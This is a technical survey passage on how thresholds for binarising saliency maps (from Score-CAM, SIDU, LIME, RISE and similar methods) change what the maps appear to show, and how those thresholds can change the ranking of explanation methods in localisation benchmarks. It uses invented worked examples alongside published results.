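Muddamsetty and colleagues report that different thresholds had "almost no effect" on the final heatmap. They do not list the thresholds they tried or give any measurements, so they may have tested only a narrow range. Moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, may change the binary values of only a few cells.

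The statement could still be true, because SIDU averages a great many masks. ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps in its last layer. If their weights are equal, the average at each place is simply the share of feature maps that exceed the threshold there. Suppose the shares are as follows:

| Place | Share above 0.3 | Share above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 60% | 40% |
| Lawn | 30% | 10% |
| Sky | 20% | 5% |

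Averaging many binary masks can produce a graded map. When the threshold rises, the lawn may switch from 1 to 0 in a single mask, but its value in the average, after min-max normalisation, only falls from 0.25 to 0.14.

If most of the feature maps respond to the same part of the background, that response remains after averaging. Suppose nine in ten maps had a value of 0.4 on the lawn in a photograph of a dog. With a threshold of 0.3, at least 90% of the maps would exceed it there, and the lawn would appear brighter than the dog. With a threshold of 0.6, at most 10% would exceed it. The choice of threshold could therefore make no difference in most photographs but change the map completely in a few.

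*Group-CAM* (Zhang, Rao and Yang, 2021) comes closest to a measured test. Its method divides the feature maps into 32 groups and sums each group, weighting every map by the gradient of the class score. It then sets values below the 70th percentile to zero, leaves the rest graded, and rescales the result into a mask. In the invented feature map, this would remove the three cells at 0.1 but keep the top-right cell at 0.3, and the background's share would fall from 27% to 16%.

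The method fills the hidden regions with a strong blur and weights each mask by how much it raises the class probability above that of the fully blurred image. Unlike in Score-CAM, this weight can be negative, so a mask that lowers the probability can remove highlights from the map.

Zhang and colleagues varied the percentile below which Group-CAM removes responses, and measured the insertion score minus the deletion score on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The difference was about 54 percentage points at the usual settings and varied by a little over 1 point. It was stable at low percentiles and fell quickly above the 70th. This gives some support to SIDU's claim, because removing the weakest responses hardly changed the score even with only 32 masks to average. But Group-CAM does not set the remaining values to one, and the average can hide large changes for some photographs.

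Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, found a similarly small effect when they removed the weakest values from a Grad-CAM map before combining it with a Score-CAM map. They measured the average drop, which is the percentage of the class probability lost when only the highlighted parts of the image remain. On ImageNet photographs, it improved slightly from 13.73% with nothing removed to 13.25% with the lowest tenth of values removed, but worsened to 15.72% with the lowest half removed because this discarded evidence that the classifier needed.

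Their results also make it hard to conclude that Group-CAM's denoising improves maps in general. Group-CAM had a higher insertion-minus-deletion score than Score-CAM on ImageNet (47.62 against 43.77), but a lower one on Pascal VOC (50.36 against 55.71) and on all four collections of plant photographs. The two methods also differ in their grouping, filling and weights, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the masks.

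The choice between binary and graded masks rests mostly on argument. Wang and colleagues preferred graded masks in Score-CAM because they were interested in regions rather than single pixels. *Group-CAM* states a similar preference for smoother masks, while SIDU uses binary ones. None of the three compared both kinds of mask within the same method.

### Background highlights in Score-CAM

Score-CAM's maps still have scattered highlights even though its masks are graded. *SS-CAM* (Wang, Naidu and colleagues, 2020) shows a Score-CAM map of a bull mastiff that spreads well beyond the dog. In Zhang and colleagues' pointing game on COCO photographs, Score-CAM's brightest point fell on the object 51.0% of the time, the lowest result of six methods. Grad-CAM scored 56.7% and Group-CAM 57.5%.

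*SS-CAM* suggests that the noise is "probably" due to a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If this means the ReLU in Score-CAM's last step, it is unlikely to be the cause. Feature maps usually come from a layer that has already removed negative values, and Score-CAM's weights are always positive, so the weighted sum usually has no negative values for the last ReLU to change. A simpler explanation is that Score-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, which also caused false highlights in the disconnected grids.

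The proposed remedy adds random noise many times, either to the feature map before masking or to the masked image, and averages the resulting scores. This changes only the weights used to sum the feature maps, so it can weaken a whole map but cannot remove the background from one that also responds to the dog.

The measured gains were accordingly small. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG16, 40.10% of the Score-CAM map's total fell inside the object's box, compared with 40.27% and 39.70% for the two versions of SS-CAM. With ResNet-18, the figures were 40.76%, 41.55% and 40.51%, in the same order. In a direct comparison of how well the highlighted areas preserved the class score, neither version beat Score-CAM on more than half of the photographs. Ten people with no background in the field chose one version in 20.6% of responses and Score-CAM in 14.9%, but this shows only which maps they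 found more convincing.

*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2020) describes another approach, called SISE. Before scoring, SISE removes all feature maps except those that raise the class score according to its gradient. It makes graded masks from the remaining maps and divides each mask by its total, so each pixel in a large mask gets less credit. In the invented example, each cell in the six-cell binary mask would get a sixth of the mask's score, while each cell in the two-cell mask would get half. The background would still get credit from the larger mask, but less.

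SISE does this at several depths of the network and then combines the results. When combining them, it does use binary masks, which remove highlights from an earlier layer wherever the next layer's map is weak. The classifier has already finished its runs by then, so these masks change the map but not the class scores.

*Ada-SISE* (Sudhakar, Sattarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) sets a stricter limit on which feature maps to use. It splits each layer's gradient scores into a low group and a high group at the threshold that best separates them, and keeps only the feature maps in the high group. This binarises the choice of feature maps, not the pixels within them. In the last layer of ResNet-50, the number of feature maps used fell from 1,008 to 551 on average.

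A poster by Sudhakar and colleagues compares the methods on Pascal VOC photographs. The table shows the percentage of each map's total that fell inside the object's box.

| Network | Score-CAM | SISE | Ada-SISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 46.42 | 60.54 | 60.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 35.56 | 66.08 | 66.40 |

SISE did much better than Score-CAM, but removing nearly half of the last layer's feature maps improved its results by only about 0.3 points. The discarded feature maps probably had little influence, and most of the remaining background must have come from feature maps that also support the class. Removing them mainly saved time, cutting the time per localisation map with ResNet-50 from 9.21 to 6.29 seconds.

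In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) describe ScoreCAM++, a compromise between graded and binary masks. Its premise is that min-max normalisation can hide the difference between strong and weak responses, so it passes the feature maps through a function such as tanh to make that difference clearer. This greatly lowered the average drop on ImageNet, although Eshghi and colleagues warn that a sharp map can still misrepresent the classifier.

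### Training a mask to become binary

A method that searches for a mask can also learn to make it binary. Extremal perturbations do this by fixing the mask's area, while Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, penalise every value between 0 and 1. For each photograph, they train a small network to draw a mask m that keeps as few pixels as possible while preserving the classifier's answer and its internal responses. Their binarisation loss is

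Σ |m − m²|

which is zero for a pixel at 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, for a pixel at 0.5. Its slope is 1 − 2m, so on its own it pushes values below 0.5 down and values above 0.5 up. In the invented feature map, the lawn's 0.3 would move towards 0 and the dog's 0.6 towards 1. The loss has no information about which of the two the classifier uses.

A second loss penalises the mask's total area, and in the published examples it is much stronger than the binarisation loss. For a photograph of a house finch, the weights were 15 for area and 0.3 for binarisation. At a mask value of m, the combined slope is 15 + 0.3(1 − 2m), which lies between 14.7 and 15.3, so the two losses push every pixel towards 0. A pixel stays visible only if the losses that preserve the classifier's answer or keep the mask smooth outweigh them.

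The sharp edges may come more from another part of the method, a hard threshold that sets each mask value to zero or one before the mask is applied to the image. A tiny change to a value of 0.6 leaves the output at 1, so the threshold provides no useful gradient for optimising the mask. EXP-CAM therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which applies the threshold when computing the output but ignores it when computing the gradient. Suhail and colleagues tested the effects of the area loss and a total variation loss, but did not test removing the binarisation loss.

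A binary mask has the advantage of leaving no faint background at 10% or 30% strength, so if the classifier still predicts the same class, the visible pixels and their surroundings were enough to produce that prediction. For a photograph of an Entlebucher dog, a mask showing about 5% of the pixels raised ResNet-18's confidence from 0.26 to 0.53.

As with other optimised masks, the classifier may be responding partly to the mask's shape or to what fills the hidden area. EXP-CAM also fills that area with random noise and requires the classifier to give the same answer. This makes the result less dependent on one filling, but the mask's outline remains visible with both fillings.

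A crisp outline does not show that the classifier ignored everything outside it. In a photograph of several zucchini, the mask kept only one. In a photograph of several otters, the method produced a separate mask for each animal. Each of these masks kept enough evidence for the classifier's answer, but the hidden otters could have provided it too. Changing the loss weights can also expand a mask from a small patch to the whole object, even when the classifier stays the same.

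Sharp masks can still show that a classifier uses the background. One mask included a dog's leash as well as the dog, which Suhail and colleagues interpret as a learned shortcut. Another covered a stinkhorn mushroom, which the classifier had labelled a goldfish, and parts of the background. Both outlines were as crisp as those around correctly recognised objects. Checking whether the classifier normally relies on the leash would require photographs with the leash removed.

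## What does the same map appear to show under different thresholds?

Binarising a map can make a stray spot vanish or look as solid as the object, depending on the rule that sets the threshold. A reader who sees only the final outline cannot check what another rule would have shown.

### How the rules work

Most rules compare every cell with one threshold and differ in how they set it:

- Fraction of the maximum: the threshold is a chosen fraction, such as 0.5, of the highest value in the map.
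- Percentile: sort the N values from lowest to highest. For the α-th percentile, the threshold is the value at position αN/100, rounded up.
- Multiple of the mean: the threshold is a chosen number, such as 2, times the average of all the cells.
- Share of the total: add up the values from the highest down until they reach a chosen share, such as half, of the map's total. Highlight the cells added so far.
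- Otsu's method: try every way of splitting the sorted values into a low group and a high group, and choose the split that makes w₀w₁(μ₁ − μ₀)² largest. Here w₀ and w₁ are the shares of cells in the two groups, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the groups' averages.

Any of these can be followed by an extra step that groups highlighted cells that touch one another and keeps only the largest group, called the largest connected region. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), which introduced class activation maps, kept everything above 20% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest region. *Region-CAM* (2025) uses 35% of the maximum with the same extra step, and cites this as common practice.

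Simonyan and colleagues used the top 5% of pixels in their map only as examples of the object's colours, and the bottom 30% as examples of the background's. A colour-based program then assigned every pixel to object or background, and they kept the largest region. They used colour because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. The outline therefore depends partly on the colours in the photograph, which may have little to do with what the classifier used.

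### One map under nine rules

This example uses an invented map of 7 by 7 cells. An object fills six cells in a row, with values of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A stray cell that doesn't touch the object has a value of 0.65. The other 42 cells are background, with values spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.3.

The table shows which cells each rule highlights. The last column gives the total when min-max normalisation comes before the rule.

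| Rule | Object cells | Stray cell | Background cells | Total | Total after min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the maximum | 6 | Yes | 21 | 28 | 12 |
| 50% of the maximum | 6 | Yes | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 70% of the maximum | 4 | No | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Twice the mean | 5 | Yes | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| 80th percentile | 6 | Yes | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 95th percentile | 3 | No | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Half of the total | 6 | Yes | 6 | 13 | 7 |
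| Otsu's method | 6 | Yes | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 50% of the maximum, largest region only | 6 | No | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The stray cell has a higher value than two of the object's cells, so no threshold can remove it and keep the whole object. A threshold of 70% of the maximum removes the stray cell, but also a third of the object. A threshold of twice the mean, 0.55, keeps the stray cell and removes the weakest object cell.

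The 80th-percentile threshold always highlights ten cells in this map, but only seven stand out. The other three are the highest background cells, at 0.300, 0.295 and 0.290. The next cell, at 0.285, is left out. A reader would see three new spots that barely differ from their surroundings.

The share-of-total rule includes background cells for another reason. Each one is faint, but the 42 together hold 62% of the map's total. The object and the stray cell hold only 38%, so six background cells are also needed to reach half.

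Only the largest-region rule, applied at half the maximum, highlights exactly the object. But it would remove the stray cell even if that cell marked evidence the classifier used. In the X-ray collection with a small cross on every tumour image, this rule could delete a correct highlight on the cross and leave a neat outline of the tumour.

The rule can also fail to remove a stray cell. At a threshold of 20% of the maximum, half of the background cells pass, and a chain of them may connect the stray cell to the object. The largest region then includes both, and a box drawn around it also covers the space between them.

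Min-max normalisation changes how many cells are selected by every rule that depends on how far the values are from zero. Subtracting the lowest value, 0.1, from every cell removes much of the background's total, so seven cells are enough to reach half of the map's total instead of 13. A threshold at 20% of the maximum selects 12 cells instead of 28. Percentiles and Otsu's method give the same result with or without the rescaling. A caption that says "threshold 0.2" is incomplete unless it also describes the rescaling.

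### A map of pure noise

Now suppose the map has no pattern. Its 49 values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.01. That standard deviation is about the random error of the lawn's value in the two-cell example of RISE with 4,000 masks. The highest of the 49 values is typically about 0.522 and the lowest about 0.478.

| Rule | Cells highlighted | After min-max |
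|---|---|---|
| 50% of the maximum | 49 | About half |
| 75% of the maximum | 49 | About 6 |
| Twice the mean | 0 | Few or none |
| 80th percentile | 10 | 10 |
| Half of the total | About half | About 17 |
| Otsu's method | About half | About half |

A threshold of half the maximum is about 0.26. RISE's positive floor keeps every cell well above that, so the threshold highlights the whole image. Min-max normalisation removes the floor but stretches the noise across the range from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.5 then falls near the middle of the noise, and about half the cells pass. At 0.75, about six cells remain, as many as the object filled in the previous map.

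Errors in a real RISE map are smoother than this. If the 49 cells behaved like only 25 independent values, the highest and lowest would usually lie closer to the average, and a threshold of 0.75 would highlight about eight cells. Those cells would also tend to form patches, and keeping only the largest patch would make the result look even more like an object.

Otsu's method works best when the values form two separate clusters. Noise forms one, which the method cuts roughly in half.

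A threshold of twice the mean correctly highlights nothing in the original noise map. But it would also highlight nothing in the two-cell image, where RISE gives the dog 0.8 and the lawn 0.5, because the mean is 0.65 and the threshold would be 1.3. An empty result from this rule may therefore be due to the floor rather than a lack of evidence. None of the rules in the table accounts for the size of the random error.

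Dividing every map in a set by the same value avoids amplifying the noise in faint maps, but one extreme image can set the scale for all the others. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) divides by the highest value in a test set of 1,000 images. If one occlusion map in such a set contained a drop of 1.0, a clear drop of 0.4 in another image would fall below a threshold of 0.5.

### Radar images and brain scans

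The best threshold also varies between real images. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*, trained a classifier on radar images of ships and aircraft, then used its maps to draw boxes around the targets. In one example, a threshold of 45% of the maximum gave a satisfactory box. A threshold of 30% included too much background, and thresholds above 45% cut off part of the target.

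When they tried three thresholds on several other images, the best one varied by image. They warn that one fixed threshold may work badly for part of a batch, and suggest adjusting it for each image. Their evidence is example pictures, with no measurements of how well the boxes fit.

Their method also multiplies the network's feature maps by the radar image, so a target that reflects radar strongly stands out in the map partly because it is bright. A thresholded region that closely matches the target's outline may therefore show the brightness of the image more than the evidence behind the classification.

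Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, measured how much the best threshold varies across maps of brain scans. They trained networks to distinguish three kinds of tumour, using a collection of 4,834 scans with each tumour outlined. They made maps of the test scans with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. For each map, they tried percentile thresholds from 70 to 97 and kept the one whose highlighted area best matched the tumour's outline.

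The best percentile ranged from 71 to 96. On a 225-by-225-pixel scan, a threshold at the 71st percentile highlights about 14,700 pixels, and one at the 96th highlights about 2,000. A fixed percentile in the middle would highlight far too much of some scans and too little of others.

Even with the best threshold for each scan, the match was poor. Nguezet and colleagues measured it with the Dice score:

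Dice = 2 × overlap / (highlighted area + tumour area)

A score of 1 means a perfect match. The average score was 0.384 for Grad-CAM++, 0.248 for Grad-CAM and 0.236 for Score-CAM, the only one of the three that perturbs the image. Changing the threshold alone could do little to improve these scores, because the search had already chosen the best percentile in its range for each map.

The search also needs the correct outline, which a doctor doesn't have for a new patient. Without it, someone would have to choose the percentile another way, and the scores would probably be lower.

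After thresholding, the method deletes regions smaller than 50 pixels and fills small gaps. This removes specks but also makes the remaining regions look more coherent than they were in the map.

The outline matters more than usual here because the system uses it to draft a written report. The system looks up which brain regions the highlighted area covers and passes their names and percentages to a language model, which writes the text. The published template for this information has no field for the map's original values. A looser threshold could add a brain region to the report without any new evidence from the classifier.

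### Tuning the threshold to match the object

Researchers often choose the threshold that best reproduces a hand-drawn box or outline. Fong and Vedaldi did this with held-out photographs for three rules: a fraction of the range after rescaling to 0–1, a share of the total, and a multiple of the mean. For sliding occlusion, the best settings were 0.30, 0.55 and 1.0, respectively.

On the invented map, those settings highlight 7, 16 and 12 cells. All three keep the object and the stray cell, but they add 0, 9 and 5 background cells, respectively. The results would look quite different to a reader, even though each setting was the best of its kind for the same method and task.

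The best setting also depends on the method that made the map. For the mean rule, it was 1.0 for occlusion maps but 5.0 for gradient maps. This is probably because gradient maps have a few very high values scattered among many low ones, so a threshold near the mean would let in a lot of speckle.

Zhou and colleagues cut their error on the ImageNet localisation test set from 42.9% to 37.1% by changing only how they turned the network's maps into boxes. The test allowed five guesses per photograph, and they had originally drawn one box for each of the five most likely classes. They switched to a tight box and a loose box for each of the top two classes and one loose box for the third. Part of the gain may come from using more guesses on the most likely classes, but having both a tight and a loose box also removes the need to find one threshold that suits every photograph.

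*Aligned explanations in neural networks* chose its thresholds on the same test images it used for scoring, which makes the result look better than it would on new images. The target was a set of triangles whose pixels were known in advance.

Tuning a threshold to match the object also rewards the removal of every off-object highlight, including real evidence.

The same concern applies to softer thresholds, which set low values to zero and leave the rest graded. Chamas, Khalfaoui-Hassani and Masquelier (2024), in *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans*, set everything below 0.3 in rescaled maps to zero because this value gave the best agreement with the parts of photographs that people had marked as informative. They note that people tended to mark only the object. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the correlation with the human maps rose from 0.61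 to 0.71. Chamas and colleagues also changed how they combined the network's feature maps, so the threshold may not account for all of the increase.

Dekdegue and colleagues instead judged their softer threshold by the average drop in class probability. This measure is less likely to favour removing background that the classifier really uses, because removing a useful region should make the drop larger. Removing the lowest tenth of values gave the best result on four of their six image collections. On Pascal VOC, the average drop stayed between 1.56% and 1.72% at every listed setting from 0 to 40%, so this test gives little reason to prefer any one threshold there.

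### Showing only the top superpixels

Many LIME images are thresholded before anyone sees them. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME and chose ten superpixels for each explanation, giving the rest no weight. Of those ten, they showed only the ones with positive weights and greyed out everything else. They used the same number throughout and left other choices to future work.

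Selecting the top ten superpixels is a percentile rule applied to superpixels instead of pixels. In one example from Rashid and colleagues, the image has 84 superpixels, so the top ten are the highest 12%.

The display shows ten superpixels even when the weights are tiny and almost equal, as they became in the hyena photograph when the number of superpixels rose. Suppose the ten highest weights in one image run from 0.20 to 0.40 and the rest are near zero, while all 84 weights in a second image run from 0.0010 to 0.0012. Both displays would show ten crisp patches. A heatmap with the same colour scale for both images would reveal the difference, but one rescaled separately for each image might not.

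The user decides how many superpixels the standard display shows, and Rashid and colleagues point out that LIME offers no guidance on the number. In the original method, changing this number can change the weights as well as which superpixels appear, because LIME selects the superpixels and then refits its linear formula using only those. Removing one superpixel may therefore shift some of its effect onto another. Refitting requires no new classifier runs.

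VisuaLIME, a rewritten version of LIME for images, lets the user choose what share of the image to highlight. According to VisuaLIME's *High-level interface*, the program adds superpixels in order of weight until they cover that share. The example in its introduction uses 20%, with green for evidence in favour of the class and red for evidence against it. The program divides the highlighted area evenly between the two colours, so a picture with strong evidence for the class and only trivial evidence against it could have similar amounts of green and red.

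VisuaLIME's developers also found a fault in how the original LIME software colours its superpixels. The strength of the colour depends on the brightest colour value in that part of the photograph, not on the superpixel's weight, so the shades carry no information about the classifier. A pale patch of lawn can therefore look more important than a dark patch of dog with a much higher weight.

People reusing software can easily confuse the binary and graded versions of a LIME map. In *Source code for lime_image* from DIANNA, another explanation package, a single setting determines whether the program returns binary masks or LIME's original scores.

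A mix-up of this kind may have affected *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025), which compared maps of 500 skin images with outlines of the lesions. It measured intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the highlight and the outline divided by the total area they cover. LIME's average IoU was 0.1565 at all three thresholds (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7), while the average for each of the other six methods changed substantially.

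Aksoy attributes this stability to LIME's use of superpixels. But superpixels with graded weights should still disappear one by one as the threshold rises. Only a map that already has two values would give the same result at every threshold. The study also reports the area under the curve of IoU for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. If the IoU never changed, that area would be 0.90 × 0.1565 = 0.1409, which is the figure reported. LIME's maps were therefore probably binary before the test began, so the result does not show how a graded LIME map responds to a threshold.

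### How people read masks, contours and heatmaps

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested whether the form of display changes what people think a map shows. They showed binary masks to one group of 30 people, contour lines to a second group of 30 and heatmaps to a third. The maps came from Grad-CAM, applied to a ResNet-50 classifier and ImageNet photographs.

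Each participant completed 60 trials. Each trial showed a photograph with the object outlined and nine versions of the same map, each with a different display setting, which for binary masks was the threshold. Participants selected every version that captured the object well, and could select none. The main outcome was how many of the nine versions they selected.

Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly. A third covered most of the object but extended well beyond it, a third lay mostly inside the object but missed much of it, and the rest partly overlapped it. To measure the fit, they binarised each map at the midpoint between its lowest and highest values and calculated its IoU with the object.

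When the fit was poor, people accepted similar numbers of contour, heatmap and mask versions. As the fit improved, they accepted more of all three, but the number rose about half as fast for masks as for the other two. For each increase of 0.1 in IoU, the model fitted to the responses predicted 0.85 more accepted contour versions, 0.80 more heatmaps and 0.44 more masks. The difference between the rates for contours and heatmaps was not significant.

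The map for one photograph of a polar bear was weak at the animal's waist, so binary masks split the bear into two pieces, and one participant accepted only three of the nine masks. A participant who saw heatmaps accepted six, apparently by overlooking the dark waist and the dim areas around the bear.

People also accepted more versions of maps that spilled beyond the object (3.59 on average) than of maps that missed much of it (2.41). For the maps that spilled over, the averages were 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people use the extra information in graded displays to discount weak areas.

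This suggests that faint noise would do less harm in a heatmap than in a binary mask. But readers may also dismiss a faint highlight on background that the classifier uses. The participants judged only whether the map fitted the object, so their answers can't show which display gives a more accurate idea of the classifier.

Another reason for the difference may be that the nine masks varied more than the nine heatmaps. As the threshold rises from near 0 to near 1, a mask shrinks from almost the whole image to a small spot, and only a few of the sizes in between fit the object. A heatmap often keeps a bright centre and dimmer surroundings over a wider range of settings.

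People favoured low thresholds when the map missed much of the object and higher ones when it extended beyond it, which makes sense because raising the threshold shrinks the highlighted area. They also tended to accept higher thresholds for contours than for masks. Contours seemed to take more mental effort than heatmaps, with average ratings of 5.60 and 4.97.

Most participants probably had little background in AI, and specialists might read the displays differently. Grad-CAM maps are also coarse and smooth, so the results may not apply to the scattered superpixels of LIME or to maps with many small spots.

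Heatmaps also have thresholds. In the study, values below a lower limit got the darkest colour and values above an upper limit got the brightest, with a gradual scale in between. The lower limit had the strongest influence on people's answers. If the two limits are equal, the heatmap becomes a binary mask, and if they are close together, it is nearly binary. With limits of 0.4 and 0.6, the invented map would show its stray cell (0.65) in the same bright colour as the object's strongest cell (1.0).

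## Can the threshold decide which explanation method looks best?

Researchers often compare explanation methods by binarising their maps and measuring how well the highlighted areas match the objects. The threshold can change how the methods rank. In one set of results, a badly chosen threshold put a weak method ahead of the strongest one. Some measures need no threshold, but other choices can affect their results just as much.

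### How a binarised map gets its score

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the highlight and the object divided by the total area they cover together. In the invented map of 7 by 7 cells, the object fills six cells. A threshold at 50% of the maximum highlights those six and one stray cell, so the IoU is 6/7, or 0.86. A threshold at 70% highlights only four of the object's cells, so the IoU is 4/6, or 0.67. A threshold at 20% highlights 28 cells, and the IoU falls to 6/28, or 0.21.

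Outlining every object by hand takes a lot of work, so many datasets have only hand-drawn boxes. For these datasets, the researcher draws the tightest box around the largest highlighted region and computes its IoU with the hand-drawn box. With the threshold at 50% of the maximum, the invented map scores a perfect 1 because the stray cell is not part of the largest region. Scattered noise artefacts can therefore leave a box score unchanged.

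### Why methods need different thresholds

Suppose two methods make maps of the same image, and both maps rank all six object cells above all 43 background cells. After max normalisation, the first map is peaked, with object values of 1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25 and background values below 0.1. The second is flat, with object values between 0.8 and 1.0 and background values spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6.

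| Threshold | IoU of the peaked map | IoU of the flat map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The first method would look better in a study with a fixed threshold of 0.2, and the second would look better in one with 0.7. Yet each map localises the object perfectly at its own best threshold.

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* shows a milder version of this in a photograph of a duck. The original class activation map, or CAM, has its highest values on the duck's face. Two later methods, Hide-and-Seek and ACoL, train the network to use more of the object, and their maps spread high values over the body. At a fixed threshold, a more spread-out map gives a larger box, which can look like an improvement. When each method used its best threshold, the IoU values differed much less.

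Later methods reported large gains over CAM. The share of ImageNet photographs with both the right class and a good enough box rose from 43.6% to 48.7%, and from 49.4% to 62.3% on a collection of bird photographs. None of these methods uses perturbation, but the scoring works the same way.

### Comparing methods at their best thresholds

The same paper introduced two measures that do not depend on a threshold fixed in advance. For datasets with boxes, it uses

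BoxAcc(τ) = share of images whose box at threshold τ has an IoU of at least 0.5

MaxBoxAcc = the highest BoxAcc at any τ

All the images share one τ, so MaxBoxAcc does not tune the threshold for each photograph. For datasets with outlines, the measure is pixel average precision, or PxAP. At each threshold, it compares two quantities:

precision(τ) = highlighted object pixels / all highlighted pixels

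recall(τ) = highlighted object pixels / all object pixels

PxAP lowers the threshold step by step and adds up the precision at each step, multiplied by the gain in recall:

PxAP = Σ precision(τₗ) × (recall(τₗ) − recall(τₗ₋₁))

Unlike the box score, PxAP penalises stray highlights, and the penalty is larger when they rank higher. In the invented map, the stray cell has the fifth-highest value. Precision is 1 for the first four object cells, then 5/6 and 6/7 for the last two, so PxAP is 0.95. If the stray cell had the highest value, PxAP would be 0.73.

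One comparison covered six methods, including CAM, on three datasets with three network architectures. CAM averaged 63.8, and the other five ranged from 1.1 points below it to 0.2 above, so most of the reported progress disappeared. The threshold was only part of the reason, because every method also had the same number of labelled images for tuning and the same training budget. A baseline that put a bright spot in the middle of every image, regardless of its content, averaged 52.3.

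Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, extended the work and found that the best thresholds were "vastly different" across datasets and architectures, while scores at those thresholds were similar. Their revised box measure, MaxBoxAccV2, averages the results for required IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It also draws a box around every highlighted region and keeps the one that fits best. This helps when the object is not the largest region, but it does not penalise a map for having many stray spots if one of its regions fits the object.

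Both measures depend on how the maps are rescaled, because they apply the same threshold to every image. CutMix averaged 0.5 points below CAM with min-max normalisation but 0.2 points above it with max normalisation. The same change took ACoL from 3.7 points below CAM to 5.4 points below. No method improved much on CAM under either normalisation.

### When no threshold can work

Even a perfect map may have no threshold that isolates the object. Choe and colleagues consider a map that gives each patch of an image the true probability that an image with such a patch shows a duck. They prove that one threshold can separate object from background only if every part of the object has at least as high a probability as every part of the background. Photographs of ducks usually show a lot of water and rarely show feet, so water may be the better clue. Any threshold low enough to include the feet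 would then also include the water, and the map would get a poor IoU even though its probabilities are correct.

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) avoids this problem by comparing maps with what the classifier uses, which may not be the object. Its test images are 64 pixels wide and contain some or all of a letter, a 10 by 10 pixel square and a 4 by 4 pixel square. Kim and colleagues trained networks to rely on particular shapes, then checked that they did by using new images that differed in only one shape.

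They tested ten explanation methods and counted an average IoU above 0.5 as a pass, a threshold they consider lenient. Most methods did reasonably well when the network relied on one shape. None passed in any setting where it relied on a combination of shapes, and some maps highlighted shapes that had no influence on the network's answer.

The size of the shapes may explain part of this drop. If a highlight extends one pixel beyond the larger square on every side, its IoU is 100/144, or 0.69. The same margin around the smaller square gives 16/36, or 0.44, which fails. The smaller square was a correct target only in the settings with combinations, and for some of those images it was the only correct target. But size cannot explain why maps highlighted the wrong shape.

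### Choosing the threshold without hand-drawn boxes

MaxBoxAcc chooses its threshold using the same boxes that it then uses for scoring. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, object that this overstates performance, because someone with only class labels could not find that threshold. Their protocol creates automatic boxes for a separate set of validation images:

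1. An existing program proposes boxes. They tried Selective Search, which merges similar neighbouring patches and needs no training; a region proposal network, or RPN, trained on boxes from other photo collections; and CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.
2. For Selective Search and the RPN, a classifier's map picks out the boxes that contain its brightest point. If several remain, the classifier's response decides between them. For CLIP, Otsu's method binarises a heatmap made from the class name, and the largest resulting box is kept.
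3. The researcher finds the threshold that best reproduces the automatic boxes and applies it to the test images.

Choosing the model and threshold with validation boxes generated automatically by the RPN or CLIP gave results close to those from hand-drawn test boxes. On the bird photographs, CAM scored 70.40% with test boxes, 68.93% with RPN boxes and 67.98% with CLIP boxes. On ImageNet, the corresponding scores were 64.06%, 62.89% and 63.88%.

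The overstatement that worried Murtaza and colleagues was real but fairly small. With the trained model unchanged, taking the threshold from hand-drawn validation boxes instead of test boxes lowered CAM's score on the birds from 70.40% to 69.20%. The score for another method, ADL, fell from 75.83% to 72.73%.

Selective Search's boxes had an average IoU of 40% with the hand-drawn boxes on the bird photographs, compared with 71% for the RPN and 69% for CLIP. The table shows the share of bird photographs with a correct box. Both columns use the model chosen with Selective Search, so only the threshold differs.

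| Method | Threshold from hand-drawn test boxes | Threshold from Selective Search boxes |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 61.20% | 22.79% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 72.69% | 22.43% |
| ACoL | 56.04% | 27.85% |
| ADL | 32.08% | 22.21% |
| CCAM | 45.97% | 31.89% |
| SCM | 80.16% | 22.02% |
| SAT | 91.33% | 28.04% |

SAT scored twice as high as CCAM with one threshold and lower than CCAM with the other, although neither method's maps had changed. SCM fell from second place to last.

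The protocol also depends indirectly on hand-drawn boxes, because the RPN learned from such boxes in other photo collections, one of which, COCO, includes birds. The automatic boxes are also meant to surround the object, so a threshold tuned to match them has the same bias against useful background as one tuned to hand-drawn boxes.

The required IoU of 0.5 is a threshold too, and it can change the ranking of methods with similar scores. On ImageNet, CAM had slightly more correct boxes than Hide-and-Seek (64.06% against 63.77%), but Hide-and-Seek had the higher average IoU (58.49% against 57.89%). Murtaza and colleagues recommend reporting the average, which treats an IoU of 0.49 and one of 0.51 as almost equal.

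### Thirteen sets of maps under three rules

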